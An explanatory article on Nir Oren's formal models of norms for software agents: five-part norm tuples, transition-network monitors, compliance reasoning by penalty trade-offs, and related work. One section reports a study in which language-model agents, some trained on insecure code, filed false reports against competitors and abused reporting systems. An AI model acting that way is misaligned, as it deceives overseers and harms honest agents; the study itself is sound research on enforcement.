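# Nir Oren's work on norms for software agents: representation, monitoring and compliance

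## How a norm is written down and tracked over time

Nir Oren is a computer scientist at the University of Aberdeen. Since 2008 he and various colleagues have built formal models of norms for multi-agent systems, in which several programs, called agents, interact while each acts on its own goals. An example is an insurer's claims program interacting with the programs of the garages it deals with. A norm is a rule about what an agent must, may or must not do, and the agent is able to break it. The models cover how to write a norm so that a computer can track it, how to detect a violation, how an agent decides whether to comply, and who may change the norms. They could make independent programs accountable by letting someone establish which program broke which rule and what follows from that.

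Independent agents need rules because no overall authority commands them. In *Electronic Business Contracts between Services*, Miles, Oren and colleagues describe businesses whose programs act as peers in this way, so contracts have to make their behaviour predictable. A designer can get agents to follow rules in two ways. Regimentation means building the system so that agents cannot break its rules, as a ticket barrier stays shut until the passenger pays. Enforcement means letting agents break the rules but detecting and penalising violations, as a ticket inspector does where there are no barriers. For Modgil, Oren and colleagues, enforcement means that an agent that fails to comply ends up with a net loss of utility, so it does worse by its own goals.

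A familiar modern form of regimentation is the smart contract, a program on a blockchain that carries out the terms of a deal automatically. Christie, Chopra and Singh (2021) object in *Hercule* that such programs lack flexibility and interfere with the autonomy of the parties. Sometimes, too, a party has to break a promise. An engine manufacturer may owe two airlines a repair at the same time and have the resources for only one. Under enforcement, it can choose which duty to break and accept the penalty. But the penalty depends on somebody noticing the breach. That requires an exact account, which the 2008 model supplies, of when a rule is in force and when an agent is in breach of it.

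The model came out of IST-CONTRACT, a project that the European Commission co-funded under its Sixth Framework Programme while Oren was at King's College London. The project studied electronic contracts, which are machine-readable contracts whose clauses are norms on the parties. Large and small businesses supplied the use cases, and the test applications included aircraft-engine maintenance, insurance settlement, software provisioning and certification testing. Oren now holds a personal chair at the University of Aberdeen and is Dean for Research Performance. His staff profile, *Professor Nir Oren*, lists formal argumentation, computational trust theory and norm-based reasoning as his specialisms, but does not give his views on AI safety or governance.

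### The five parts of a norm

*Towards a Formalisation of Electronic Contracting Environments*, a 2008 workshop paper by Oren, Panagiotidi and colleagues, starts with requirements for contract clauses. It should be possible to tell whether a violation took place, and where possible who caused it, and to check in advance whether anyone could ever comply with a clause. Agents should also be able to use the clauses in their planning. Some clauses must depend on others, as with "park legally" and "if you park illegally, pay a fine". The second is a contrary-to-duty obligation, which arises when someone violates another obligation.

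Their answer is to write every norm as a tuple, an ordered list, of five parts:

- the type, which is either obligation or permission;
- the activation condition, the situation in which the norm comes into force;
- the normative condition, the state or action that the norm obliges or permits;
- the expiration condition, the situation in which a norm in force ceases to bind;
- the target, the agents that the norm affects.

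A prohibition is an obligation with a negated normative condition, not a third type of norm. For example, a ban on fitting second-hand parts becomes an obligation to ensure that no second-hand part is fitted. Every part of a norm except its type is a formula of first-order logic, the standard logic of predicates, variables and quantifiers.

Once activated, a norm stays in force until its expiration condition becomes true, even if its activation condition no longer holds. For example, a duty that begins when a car arrives at a garage continues after the owner drives the car away, unless the car's departure meets the expiration condition.

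A clause in this form is an abstract norm, a general rule not yet applied to any case. Croitoru, Oren and colleagues (2012), in *Graphical norms via conceptual graphs*, restate the model with a garage's promise to repair any car within seven days of its arrival (the variable for the current time is shortened here to Now):

```
⟨ obligation,
  arrivesAtRepairShop(X, Car, T1),
  repaired(Car) ∨ (currentTime(Now) ∧ before(Now, T1 + 7 days)),
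  repaired(Car),
  repairShop(X) ⟩
```

The symbol ∨ means "or" and ∧ means "and". The third line, the normative condition, is therefore true as long as the car is repaired or the deadline has not passed. The fourth line ends the duty when, and only when, the car is repaired.

Suppose that car1 arrives at Bob's garage at time 12. The system's facts now match the activation condition, with X as bob, Car as car1 and T1 as 12. The system makes a copy of the norm and puts the same values into the other parts, which fixes the deadline at 19. This copy, called the instantiated norm, binds Bob. The variable Now isn't given a fixed value because it changes over time. If a second car arrives, the same abstract norm produces a second copy with its own deadline, and Bob can breach one without breaching the other.

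Contracts usually refer to roles such as "the repairer" or "the broker" rather than named firms, so that different parties can sign the same text. The 2008 model does the same. A contract document has four components: a background theory (the facts, vocabulary and general rules that give the terms their meaning), a set of abstract norms, a set of roles, and a mapping from roles to named agents. Roles can have parents. If "repairer" is a parent of "car repairer", every clause that applies to repairers also applies to car repairers. A contract may impose norms only on its own parties, and it is only a proposal until they agree to it.

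### From one state to the next

Oren and colleagues track norms over time with a sequence of normative states, NS0, NS1, NS2 and so on. Each state records three sets of instantiated norms: those whose normative condition is now true, those whose normative condition is now false, and those whose expiration condition is now true. Every norm in force is in one of the first two sets, and an expiring norm is also in the third. NS0 is empty. They build each later state from the previous one by adding any norms whose activation condition now holds, removing those that had already expired, and evaluating the conditions again against the current facts.

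The verdicts that matter for a contract then take a line each. For an instantiated norm n and a state NSi:

- violated(NSi, n) holds if n is an obligation and its normative condition is false in NSi;
- fulfilled(NSi, n) holds if n expires in NSi and violated(NSi, n) does not hold;
- unfulfilled(NSi, n) holds if n expires in NSi and violated(NSi, n) does hold.

So an obligation can be violated at some moments and not at others, but it counts as fulfilled or unfulfilled only when it ends.

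The workshop paper's formulas need some correction to do this. The predicate for "false in NSi" covers a norm that has just become false, but its other clause tests whether the norm was false in the previous state, NSi−1. The predicate for "true" has the same fault. As printed, they make a norm whose condition has just changed from true to false count as both true and false, and a duty that an agent has just performed still counts as violated. The formula for a newly instantiated norm also contains "not expired" where the explanation beneath it has "expired". These errors don't affect the underlying idea, and the paper's worked example makes the intended meaning clear, but anyone who programmed the formulas as printed would get wrong verdicts.

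### The late repair, state by state

The worked example is a contract between a garage, Bob Repairs, and an insurance broker, Damage Secure. It has two clauses. The first obliges Bob to repair a car within seven days of the start of the contract, provided that the car is at the shop. The second obliges him to pay a fine if he violates the first:

```
⟨ obligation, violated(nm1), done(payFine()), finePaid(), BobRepairs ⟩
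```

Here nm1 is the label of the repair clause, so the fine depends directly on the status of another norm.

The printed tuple for nm1 cannot be right. Its normative condition is "the car is at the repair shop" and its expiration condition is "on time, or repaired". Bob would then have a duty to keep the car on his premises, and that duty would lapse at once, because he is on time on the first day. The paper's walk-through requires the version that Croitoru and colleagues printed four years later, in which the normative condition is "on time, or repaired" and the expiration condition is "repaired".

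| State | What happens | Repair duty | Fine duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| NS0 | Nothing yet | Not in force | Not in force |
| NS1 | The car is at the shop | In force, condition true | Not in force |
| NS2 | The deadline is still ahead | In force, condition true | Not in force |
| NS3 | Seven days have passed | Violated | In force, and violated |
| NS4 | Bob pays the fine | Still violated | Expires, fulfilled |
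| NS5 | Bob repairs the car | Expires, fulfilled | No longer in force |

Paying the fine does not release Bob from the repair. This is deliberate, and the paper shows how to write the other kind of contract by adding "or seven days have passed" to the expiration condition of the repair duty. The unfulfilled duty then expires at the deadline, and only the fine remains. Real contracts differ on this point, and the model can represent either kind with a one-clause change to the expiration condition.

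In the table, the repair duty ends as "fulfilled" at NS5, the same verdict Bob would have received if he had finished on day two. The duty expires only when the car is repaired, and a repaired car makes the normative condition true, so no copy of this norm can end unfulfilled, however late the work. Only the entries for NS3 and NS4 show that the work was late. To judge which garages are reliable, a broker therefore has to keep the whole sequence of states and search it for past violations.

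The other oddity is at NS3. When the duty to pay the fine comes into force, its normative condition, "Bob has paid", is already false. By the definition, the duty is therefore violated from its first moment, before Bob has had any chance to pay. This has no consequence in this contract, but if a third clause imposed a surcharge on anyone who violates the duty to pay, Bob would owe the surcharge at the same instant as the fine. The problem goes away if the clause is written like the repair duty, with time to pay included in the normative condition ("paid, or the payment deadline is still ahead"). The model can express this, but the drafter must add a grace period to every duty to do something, and this two-clause contract omits it from the duty to pay.

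A related problem is how often the fine falls due, because an expired norm can come back into force if its activation condition still holds. If Bob had paid and then left the car untouched for another month, he would still have been violating nm1, which would have been grounds for a new copy of the fine. He would owe more money if "fine paid" referred only to the latest payment, but not if it were a lasting fact, since each new copy would then expire immediately. Oren and his co-authors count it as a strength that a contract can levy penalties throughout a violation, but the example doesn't indicate which meaning of "fine paid" they intended.

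The project also had a second, looser scheme for warning a business before a violation, which businesses often want. Miles and colleagues describe "critical states" of an obligation, using a contract under which a manufacturer must service an airline's engines within the preferred time in at least 90% of cases. After an initial period, the obligation counts as satisfactory while fewer than 5% of cases have run late, as in danger between 5% and 10%, and as failed above 10%. The manufacturer can move resources to that airline when the danger state begins. Under this scheme, an obligation to achieve something fails once the goal can no longer be achieved. A repair "within seven days" can no longer be achieved on day eight, so the failure would stand even if Bob finished the work on day nine. The project's two accounts of an obligation therefore differ on whether late performance cancels the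 breach.

### Permissions as exceptions

The 2008 workshop paper treats permissions as one of two types of norm, and a permission's normative condition describes what the agent may do. But the definition of violated() does not refer to permissions, which leaves their role unclear. If one clause obliges Bob to finish in seven days and another permits him to take fourteen, he is in violation on day eight despite the permission.

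The later papers close this gap by treating a permission as an exception. Miles and colleagues treat it as an exception to a prohibition, and add that granting a permission is meaningless where nothing was prohibited. Croitoru and colleagues extend the idea to obligations. In their restatement, an obligation in force is violated if its normative condition is false and no permission allows the negation of that condition. They attribute this definition to the revised version of the 2008 workshop paper, published in *Coordination, Organizations, Institutions and Norms in Agent Systems IV*. The omission is therefore in the workshop text, and the authors seem to have corrected it quickly.

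When norms have exceptions, a norm's status depends on more than the norm itself, and in a large contract it becomes hard to see why an agent is or is not in breach. Croitoru and colleagues propose showing this visually. They turn each norm into a tree with its type and target at the root, and its activation, normative and expiration conditions on the three levels below. The tree branches wherever a condition contains an "or". Each node holds a conceptual graph, a small diagram of things and relations that translates exactly into first-order logic. The software colours a node grey if the known facts satisfy its graph and black if they do not. An obligation is violated only if every node at the level of the normative condition is black, excluding any node that a permission contradicts.

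In their garage example, a power failure at time 14 gives Bob extra time. The permission allows the car to be unrepaired, which contradicts the obligation's "repaired" node, so Bob is not in violation when day 19 passes. As printed, though, the permission expires when the date is before day 28, which is true from the outset, so the permission would end as soon as it began. The condition should be reversed. This is the second time that a time limit has been reversed or put in the wrong field in these authors' own short examples, which suggests that the five-part format is harder to write than to read.

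Their second example exposes a problem with the rule. In a state of emergency, a rescue unit must travel to each casualty and then either collect them or give them medicine. A permission excuses the unit from medicating the dead. If a unit with space and medicine to spare learns of a dead casualty and does nothing, Croitoru and colleagues conclude that it has violated nothing, because the permission excuses it from the "travel and medicate" branch and one excused branch is enough to avoid a violation. But the unit could still have collected the body, so a permission that was only about medicine has excused it from the whole obligation. Anyone who writes permissions under this rule has to check them against every alternative in every obligation they affect, which is the sort of interaction the diagrams were supposed to make manageable. Croitoru and colleagues had only anecdotal evidence from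 early trials on whether the diagrams help people, and said that proper user studies were still to come.

### How the model differs from its rivals

Philosophers and logicians had studied obligation long before this, mostly in deontic logic, the branch of logic that deals with what is obligatory and permitted. Unlike most of that tradition, Oren and colleagues let a violation end while the norm stays in force. They want to track which duties are in force at a given time and which of those someone is failing to meet. They report that a 2007 framework by Fornara and Colombetti, otherwise close to their own, allows a violation to occur only once, which rules out a charge for each day of delay. Croitoru and colleagues make a similar complaint about a 2007 system by Governatori and others, in which a norm ends when the system acquires a "defeater", a rule that blocks it. Bringing the norm back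 requires a defeater for the defeater, and these accumulate in a system that runs for years.

Two other approaches had already tracked contracts over time. Farrell and colleagues (2005) used the event calculus, a logic for working out which facts hold after a series of events. Oren and colleagues call the resulting contracts unwieldy and unrealistic, and say the approach has too few predicates for describing a norm's status. Daskalopulu (2000) used Petri nets, diagrams in which tokens move from place to place as a process advances. Oren and colleagues object that this method suits contracts that can be laid out as a workflow. A duty that may arise at any time, lapse and arise again is hard to represent in such a diagram.

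The objections are plausible but brief, and the paper contains no contract written both ways for comparison. The objection to the event calculus is also weaker than it looks, because the event calculus could be used inside the five fields. Croitoru and colleagues concede that their tuples mix events, such as a car's arrival, with lasting states, such as a car's being repaired, and they name the event calculus as a language that would separate the two. The 2008 model adds the fields themselves and a fixed vocabulary for the life of a norm, neither of which depends on the underlying logic. The paper's further claim, that one can verify a contract in advance by simulating it forward, is supported by only a single sentence, with no worked example.

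All of these verdicts assume that the facts are known. In the model, each agent that reasons about norms keeps its own sequence of normative states, built from what it knows. If every agent can see everything, the sequences are identical. Otherwise, Bob's program may record a repair on day six while Damage Secure's records none until day nine, and one of them finds a violation while the other does not, even though both use the same definitions. Oren and his co-authors propose that the contract name the agent whose record decides when penalties are due.

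## How a monitor decides that a norm has been broken

Treating one agent's record as decisive settles a dispute only if both sides accept the evidence behind it. In *Monitoring Compliance with E-Contracts and Norms*, Modgil, Oren and colleagues begin with a sale where the two sides might disagree about the evidence. Once a supplier tells a buyer that goods are in stock, the buyer must cancel or accept the order within seven days, and its finance department must pay if the order is accepted. If the supplier's word is the proof of payment, the supplier can stay silent after being paid in full, and the buyer faces a penalty. If the proof is instead a message from the finance department announcing the payment, the department can send the message without paying and escape the penalty.

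Their solution is for the parties to agree in advance on what will count as evidence and who will report it. For example, money in the supplier's account counts as payment, and a trusted observer, such as the bank, reports whether it is there. Recording the agreement also makes a penalty harder to contest. The phrase "counts as" comes from the philosopher John Searle, who argued that institutional facts depend on people agreeing to treat plain facts as institutional ones. The framework built on this idea dates from 2009, and the journal version from 2015.

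### From observer to manager

Modgil and colleagues set seven requirements for any framework for monitoring norms. Two apply to the parties, who must agree on what counts as fulfilling or violating each norm and on whom they trust to report it. Two apply to the monitor, the agent that works out each norm's status. It must report and explain violations, and it must tell agents when a norm comes into force or lapses and what penalty they risk, because a penalty can deter only agents who know about it. The other three concern how the monitor stores norms. Each norm must be recorded without assumptions about the system it came from. The format must handle complicated conduct by several agents together, and it must cover both duties to achieve something once and duties to keep something up, such as driving on the left.

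Observers report only whether a stated fact holds. The monitor matches these reports against the norms and tells a manager agent which norms have been broken and by whom. The manager then imposes the sanctions. None of them inspects the internal workings of the agents being monitored, so the framework can cover programs from different firms whose code is private.

Each fact has exactly one entrusted observer, and the monitor ignores the same report from anyone else. This stops the supplier or the finance department from giving it evidence, but if the observer makes a mistake, the monitor bases its verdict on that mistake. Modgil and colleagues suggest that norms could bind the observers and monitors too, with other agents watching them. That would make collusion harder, although an agent at the end of the chain would still be unwatched. They also mention a 2002 alternative by Daskalopulu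 and colleagues, who assumed that observers could be wrong and combined their reports to find the most likely state of the contract.

### Five states and the arcs between them

The monitor follows each norm on a transition network, a diagram of states joined by labelled arcs. Every norm has the same five states, and the conditions in its tuple supply the labels:

| Move | Label on the arc |
|---|---|
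| Abstract to activated | Activation condition |
| Activated or violated to not violated | Normative condition |
| Activated or not violated to violated | Negation of the normative condition |
| Violated or not violated to expired | Expiration condition |

As in the 2008 model, an obligation counts as fulfilled only if it expires from "not violated".

Where a condition contains an "or", each alternative gets its own arc, so the arc that the monitor crosses also gives the reason for the verdict. In the sale, two arcs lead to "violated" after seven days, one labelled "not cancelled and not accepted" and the other "not cancelled and not paid". If the buyer accepted the order but no payment arrived, only the second arc fits, which points to the finance department. If the buyer never replied, both arcs fit and the monitor crosses whichever it tests first, so it may report an unpaid bill when the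 real failure was that the buyer didn't reply.

The monitor's control loop works as follows:

1. It takes the next message from its queue and adds it to a store.
2. It checks every abstract norm. Where an activation condition now holds, it makes a copy with the names and dates filled in and moves the copy to "activated".
3. It checks every copy in force, testing the arcs to "violated" first, then those to "not violated", then those to "expired".
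4. It notifies the manager of any change.

In the third step, the monitor must test for violation before it tests for expiry. For example, a traffic warden who finds a car on a yellow line between 2pm and 3pm must post a penalty notice or call a tow truck before leaving the scene. The duty expires when the warden does either of these things or leaves. While the warden is still there, the duty is in the state "not violated". If the warden leaves without doing either, two arcs out of that state apply, because leaving both violates the duty and ends it. A monitor that tested for expiry first would move the duty straight from "not violated" to "expired" and wrongly record it as fulfilled.

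The loop printed in the journal version seems to undo this. On the usual reading of its instructions, it tests for violation and expiry in a single pass and notifies the manager only at the end. The warden's duty would move to "violated" and then to "expired", and the manager would be notified only of the expiry. *Monitoring and Explanation of Contract Execution*, a 2009 companion study by Meneguzzi, Modgil and colleagues, gives an earlier loop that notifies the manager as soon as a norm is violated or expires, but does not fix the order of the tests. A correct monitor needs both immediate notification and a fixed order of tests.

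### The aerospace trial

Modgil and colleagues tried the framework on a simulated contract for servicing aircraft engines. The parties are an engine manufacturer called Rolling Royce and a service site called Heathhedge. A repair order activates three norms for Heathhedge, which must repair the engine within seven days, must not order parts from a maker called Cmans, and may order them from another called Loylands. An observer agent relays every message to the monitor, which checks the norms once a second. Each day in the contract lasts one minute in the simulation, so Heathhedge must finish a repair ordered at 13.00 by 13.07.

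In one scenario, Heathhedge sends a message at 13.04 that it has repaired the engine. The repair duty has been in the state "not violated" since the order arrived, and the message meets its expiration condition, so the monitor reports that the duty has expired and was fulfilled. In another, no such message has arrived by 13.08, so the normative condition is now false. The monitor moves the duty to "violated", then to "expired", and reports both. Unlike the garage's duty in the 2008 workshop paper, this duty ends at the deadline, so a late repair can't change the result to "fulfilled". But the contract would need another clause to require Heathhedge to keep working on the engine after day seven. In the remaining two scenarios, Heathhedge orders a bearing. The monitor reports the order from Cmans as a violation and the order from Loylands as use of the permission.

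All four verdicts were as the authors intended, but this was a proof of concept with one engine and an observer that saw every message. The authors did not measure error rates or test how the monitor performs with large numbers of norms. They expect it to scale because each network runs independently, and Meneguzzi and colleagues add that the networks could be divided among several computers.

The finding that the repair obligation was fulfilled also rests on weak evidence. The "repaired" message comes from Heathhedge, which could send it without repairing the engine, just as the finance department could announce a payment it never made. Modgil and colleagues point this out and call the choice of evidence "unwise". A trusted observer wouldn't have helped, because the observer truthfully reported that Heathhedge had sent the message. The framework protects the parties against false reports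 of the agreed evidence, but they can still agree on poor evidence.

Missing reports can also cause errors, because the monitor treats unreported events as if they did not happen. If Heathhedge repairs the engine and the message gets lost, the monitor will wrongly report a violation. If Heathhedge orders a part from Cmans and the observer misses the order, the monitor will find that it complied. Lost reports therefore tend to produce false violations under duties to act and missed violations under bans. None of the four scenarios includes a lost or false report.

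Modgil and colleagues also treat permissions inconsistently. In their definition of the networks, a permission that an agent is using is in the state that means "not violated" for an obligation, but in their control loop and the Loylands scenario it is in the state that means "violated". If a programmer built the networks from the definition and the notices from the loop, the manager would receive notices that Heathhedge was using its permission exactly when it was not.

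### From the violation to its cause

When the monitor reports a violation, the parties have the name of the agent that broke the norm, the condition that put it in breach, and evidence that they agreed on. This is a good basis for imposing a penalty, but it doesn't explain why the agent failed. The parties would need to know that to judge whether the penalty is fair or to prevent a repeat.

Meneguzzi and colleagues simulated a case of this kind. A service site asks two suppliers for bids on a part and chooses one that promises delivery in time. The part arrives late, and so does the engine. A monitor that follows only the contract's norms can report that a repair request arrived, that the site ordered a part and that the engine was not ready on time. Its report leaves out the supplier's broken promise, because the contract between the site and the engine manufacturer covers which suppliers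 the site may use, but not how they bid or deliver.

To remedy this, they add explanation networks, which follow events that the contract does not regulate. One might follow the bids and another the delivery of parts. An explanation network has the form of a permission, so no agent can violate it, and its only purpose is to make the monitor collect more observations. The monitor then links networks that share an observation. The repair request leads to the search for a part, the supplier's reply leads to the order, and the order leads to the late delivery. In a further simulation, one permitted supplier is too slow, the other has no stock, and the contract bans the only supplier that could deliver. A designer who sees this chain might relax the ban for such cases, and in the revised simulation the site finishes on time.

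The technique suits simulations better than live contracts. A user who finds an explanation not detailed enough can add networks and run the simulation again. Under a live contract, a past event such as a repair can't be rerun, and the monitor will have no record of events it was not following. The links also show only that two norms involve the same event, so a person still has to judge whether one failure caused the other. Modgil and colleagues list explanation networks as future work in the journal version, although their 2009 study had already run them.

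They also propose adding danger states, like those Miles and colleagues describe, to the networks. If Loylands refuses to supply a part, the repair duty would enter a danger state, and Heathhedge could act before the deadline. The monitor's designers would find such states by studying what usually precedes a violation. In the paper's sketch, the only arc out of a danger state leads to "violated", so a working version would need another arc for an agent that recovers and finishes on time.

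### When the monitor cannot see everything

The framework assumes that observers see every relevant fact, an assumption Oren later dropped. In *Bounded-Monitor Placement in Normative Environments*, Krzisch, Oren and Meneguzzi give each monitor a cost and each norm a figure for the harm that breaking it does, and ask which monitors to buy on a fixed budget. Trying every combination becomes impractical beyond a small number of norms. One of their shortcuts repeatedly picks the norm with the most harm per unit of extra monitoring cost, counting monitors already chosen as free. It handled almost 300 norms in under a second and, in tests on eight standard planning problems, usually came closer to the best possible choice than their other shortcuts. They assume that the penalty for a detectable violation is large enough to prevent it, so under this scheme the norms that the budget leaves out are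 not enforced.

Other researchers use a monitor's observations to infer actions it did not see. Criado and Such (2015), in *Norm Monitoring under Partial Action Observability*, describe three robots that must not enter an occupied office, in a building with cameras in only some corridors. Two robots enter office A through unwatched corridors while another robot is there, and a monitor that relies on the cameras alone detects neither violation. But one of the offenders is known to have started in office E, and a step later a camera shows that robot leaving office A. A robot makes one move at a time, so it must have gone from E to A while A was occupied. Reconstructing unseen actions in this way significantly increased the number of violations the monitor found. The approach also avoids some of the earlier framework's false accusations, because it treats an unreported event as unknown, whereas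 that framework assumes the event did not happen.

Norms can also be changed to fit the monitor. *Monitoring norms*, a 2018 survey by Dastani, Torroni and Yorke-Smith, describes work by Alechina and colleagues that weakens a norm until the available monitor can detect every breach of it. The survey counts the design by Modgil, Oren and their co-authors among the pioneering ones, because most others treated the monitor as an abstract component and seldom built it. It also lists problems that remained open. The agent that breaks a norm may not be the one at fault, as with the late part. Agents that monitor each other may have no reason to spend resources on it, or may gain from reporting inaccurately.

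### Language models as judges and witnesses

Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, test that last problem in simulated markets where agents built from language models compete at social media marketing, chatbot services or fishing. The norms are in plain language, for example a ban on deceptive product claims. Agents can report each other, and an agent that loses a case is removed from the market. Half of the agents are bad actors. Some are models that the researchers trained further on insecure code and bad advice, both unrelated to the markets. Others have prompts that range from an order to win at all costs to an explicit instruction to abuse the reporting system.

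In the simplest mechanism, any report removes its target, so a rival's accusation counts as proof, as in the supplier's case. The specially trained bad actors filed false reports against competitors, although nobody had taught them to. In the marketing and chatbot markets, good agents disappeared nearly as fast as bad ones. In the fishing market, the same kind of agent reported mostly accurately, since a rival that overfishes leaves less for everyone else. A witness with a stake in the outcome can evidently be reliable if accurate reporting benefits it.

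Ye and Steinhardt then compared five mechanisms in 12 combinations of market and bad actor. Their score compares removals of agents that broke a norm with removals of agents that did not, and a score of 1 is no better than chance.

| Mechanism | How it treats a report | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Removes the accused at once | 0.74 | 3.14 |
| Checked | Removes the accused if a small language model confirms the report | 0.92 | 5.07 |
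| Backfire | As Checked, but removes the reporter if the model rejects the report | 0.72 | 6.83 |
| RepVote | Checks a report only when the accusers' combined reputation is high enough | 1.25 | 7.65 |
| EscRepVote | As RepVote, but each further false report costs more reputation | 1.77 | 4.47 |

EscRepVote came first or second in 11 of the 12 settings. It calculates an agent's reputation from v, the number of its reports that proved valid, and f, the number that proved false:

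```
reputation = (2 + v) / (3 + v + k × (1 + 2 + … + f))
```

A new agent starts with a reputation of 2/3, just enough for its report alone to trigger a check. If the penalty factor k is 3, one false report cuts its reputation to 1/3 and a second to 1/6, after which it can trigger a check only if other agents join the accusation. Backfire did best against agents explicitly instructed to abuse the system. But it also removes good agents that make honest mistakes, and in one setting it did worse than chance.

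These scores depend on another language model that decides which agents actually broke a norm. Ye and Steinhardt found that it agreed with a more expensive model on 81–89% of agents, and that its errors tended to be missed violations. They did not test it against bad actors that try to deceive it.

An older pilot shows how a good overall score can hide missed violations. He, Ranathunga and colleagues (2024), in *Norm Violation Detection in Multi-Agent Systems using Large Language Models*, asked three models whether characters in 80 short stories had broken any of 10 household norms, and compared the answers with the majority view of three people. The best model, ChatGPT-4, agreed with the majority 86% of the time. But it missed 51% of the violations that people found, and disagreed on only 4% of the cases where people found none. These figures imply that only about a fifth of the cases were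 violations, so a program that always answered "no violation" would have scored about 80%. Those models are long out of date, but tests of newer ones should still report missed violations separately.

ChatGPT-4 also did better on prohibitions (90%) than on obligations (83%). He and his colleagues suggest that prohibitions may be more common in the training data. It may also be harder to notice that something failed to happen than that something did. They had to tell the models in the prompt that any event a story leaves out did not occur. The contract monitor applies the same rule to missing reports.

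Language models are attractive because nobody has to translate the norms into logic by hand. *Social Norm Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models* (2026), which evaluates models that judge from both text and images, lists this translation as a drawback of the older methods. The two approaches could also work together. Modgil and colleagues let the parties to a contract choose any source that can report whether a fact holds as a trusted observer. A contract could therefore name a language model to decide whether an advertisement is deceptive, and leave the deadlines and penalties to the transition network. The monitor would still record which condition failed and which observer reported it, but its verdict would be only as reliable as the model's reading of the advertisement.

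## How an agent decides whether to comply and learns unstated norms

*Acting on Norm Constrained Plans* (2011), by Oren, Vasconcelos and colleagues, describes an agent that decides whether to comply with a norm by adding up gains and losses. The agent starts from a ready-made plan, because designers usually write plans before they know which norms will apply.

One of their examples is a plan to set up a refugee camp. The agent must gather intelligence about the site, clear it, and build the camp and its roads. It can clear the site itself or hire another organisation to do so. The plan is an AND/OR tree, in which the agent must complete every branch below an AND node but only one branch below an OR node. Norms restrict the values that the plan leaves open, such as the coordinates of the site.

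Obligation therefore means something different here than in the 2008 model, where the garage owner Bob violates his duty to repair a car if he does nothing. In the 2011 paper, an obligation restricts how an agent performs an action but doesn't require the agent to perform it. For example, a norm may oblige an agent that clears ground to do so within a certain area, but the norm doesn't apply if the agent hires someone else to do it. An agent can thus avoid an obligation by taking another branch of its plan, and the model cannot express a duty like Bob's. Oren and his co-authors leave duties to act for future work, and say that adding them would make the method usable for electronic contracts.

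The agent searches for the best way to carry out its plan as follows:

1. It takes the highest-scoring partial course of action found so far and looks at the next action.
2. It finds the norms that apply to that action.
3. It tries every subset of these norms, assuming that it obeys the norms in the subset and ignores the rest.
4. It discards any subset whose norms contradict each other, so that no values satisfy them all.
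5. For each remaining subset, it adds the gains from obeying norms and subtracts the losses from ignoring them, along with the cost of the action.
6. It works out which norms the action would bring into force or end, and returns the longer course of action to the list.

Using a permission can also have drawbacks. An agent permitted to build the camp further away than usual might still lose some of the society's trust by doing so.

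At each step of the plan, an agent with n applicable norms has 2^n subsets of them it could obey, so ten norms give 1,024 subsets and twenty give more than a million. An agent that searches all of these subsets is norm-aware, meaning it weighs norms when choosing actions and may decide to violate one. A norm-compliant agent acts only when it can obey every applicable norm, so it tries only the full set.

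### The bomb-clearing trial

Oren and colleagues compared the two kinds of agent on a grid where some squares contain bombs. On each turn the agent scans its surroundings, moves one square or stays put, and then explodes a bomb, picks one up or does nothing. It gains 10 points for exploding a bomb and 5 for picking one up. It loses 1 point for moving onto a square with a dangerous bomb and 100 for exploding a bomb within one square of itself.

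The two agents behave differently when dangerous bombs surround them:

| Option | Total |
|---|---|
| Stay put and do nothing | 0 |
| Explode a neighbouring bomb | 10 − 100 = −90 |
| Step onto a dangerous square, then explode the bomb on the opposite side, now two squares away | −1 + 10 = 9 |

The norm-aware agent takes the third option, which also opens a way out, while the norm-compliant agent stays where it is because every move would break a norm.

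The search as printed would miss this plan. It extends the highest-scoring option first and stops when it reaches a complete plan. Staying put is a complete plan worth 0, while the better plan scores −1 until the bomb explodes, so the search would stop at staying put. The program itself evidently kept searching, since its authors report that it evaluated every way of carrying out the plan.

Over randomly generated worlds, the norm-aware agent did only slightly better on average, and the authors give no figure for the improvement. They explain that the two agents choose differently only when an agent is hemmed in. The trial therefore shows that breaking a norm can benefit an agent in a situation designed for it, but not how often such situations arise in real work.

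Both agents took about 13 seconds to choose an action on a 2.4 GHz computer. The norm-compliant agent doesn't try every subset of norms, so most of that time probably went on considering the many ways of carrying out the plan. The authors suggest shortcuts, such as assuming that the rest of the plan will involve no more violations. The search can also stop early and return the best plan found so far.

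The more useful result for anyone regulating agents is that norms changed an agent's behaviour without any change to its plans. Without norms, an agent with this plan would wander onto dangerous squares and set off explosions beside itself, which the designer can correct by adding norms.

### Compliance at a price

The norms have this effect only through their penalties. If the penalty for stepping onto a dangerous square were 11 instead of 1, the norm-aware agent would stay put. If the penalty for exploding a bomb at close range were less than 1 instead of 100, the agent would set off a neighbouring bomb without moving away first. Because every penalty is finite, a large enough reward will outweigh any norm. Whoever sets the penalties decides which norms the agent will break, so if the agent's owner sets them, a society's rules bind the agent only as far as the owner wishes.

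A society can impose its own fines, but a fine deters an agent only if the agent expects to pay it. The 2011 agent treats every loss as certain. *An Agent-Centric Perspective on Norm Enforcement and Sanctions* (Yan, Nardin and colleagues, 2024) describes a design by Fagundes and colleagues in which the agent also considers the probability of detection. Suppose entering a dangerous square brings a reward of 10 and a fine of 20. An agent that is sure to be caught will not enter. If the monitor detects only 40% of entries, the expected fine falls to 8, so entering becomes worthwhile and the monitor's misses lead to more violations.

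Shams, De Vos and colleagues (2017), in *Practical Reasoning with Norms for Autonomous Software Agents (Full Edition)*, criticise the 2011 method on several points, although Vasconcelos co-wrote both papers. They note that the agent has a ready-made plan for a single goal and has to start again if a step fails and invalidates the rest. They also include the method among those that lean towards compliance. That seems fair even though the agent breaks a norm for a net gain of 9, because the 10 points it earned came from obeying a different norm, which obliged it to explode dangerous bombs. The agent was trading one norm against another, whereas Shams and her co-authors want agents to weigh norms against their goals as well.

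The agent designed by Shams and colleagues generates its plans and can pursue several goals. In their earthquake example, running a hospital is worth 25 points and organising a survivors' camp is worth 18. The agent loses 5 points each time it builds a shelter too soon after detecting a shock. One plan runs only the hospital and scores 25. Another achieves both goals but breaks the shelter rule twice, and scores 33. The best plan schedules the work to achieve both goals without a violation, and scores 43. If that schedule were unavailable, the agent would choose the 33-point plan and break the rule twice. This design answers the objection about single goals, but Shams and colleagues did not implement replanning, so their program has the same weakness when a step fails.

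Oren and several of the same co-authors developed the approach further in a 2015 design called Nu-BDI. "BDI" stands for belief, desire and intention, the three components of a common type of agent. According to Yan and colleagues, a Nu-BDI agent marks each step of its plans with the restrictions that norms place on it, ranks the plans by utility and chooses the one that violates the norms least. Shams and her co-authors say that Nu-BDI's designers paid much more attention to computing time than earlier designers did, and reported that it was reasonable.

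### Settling conflicts by argument

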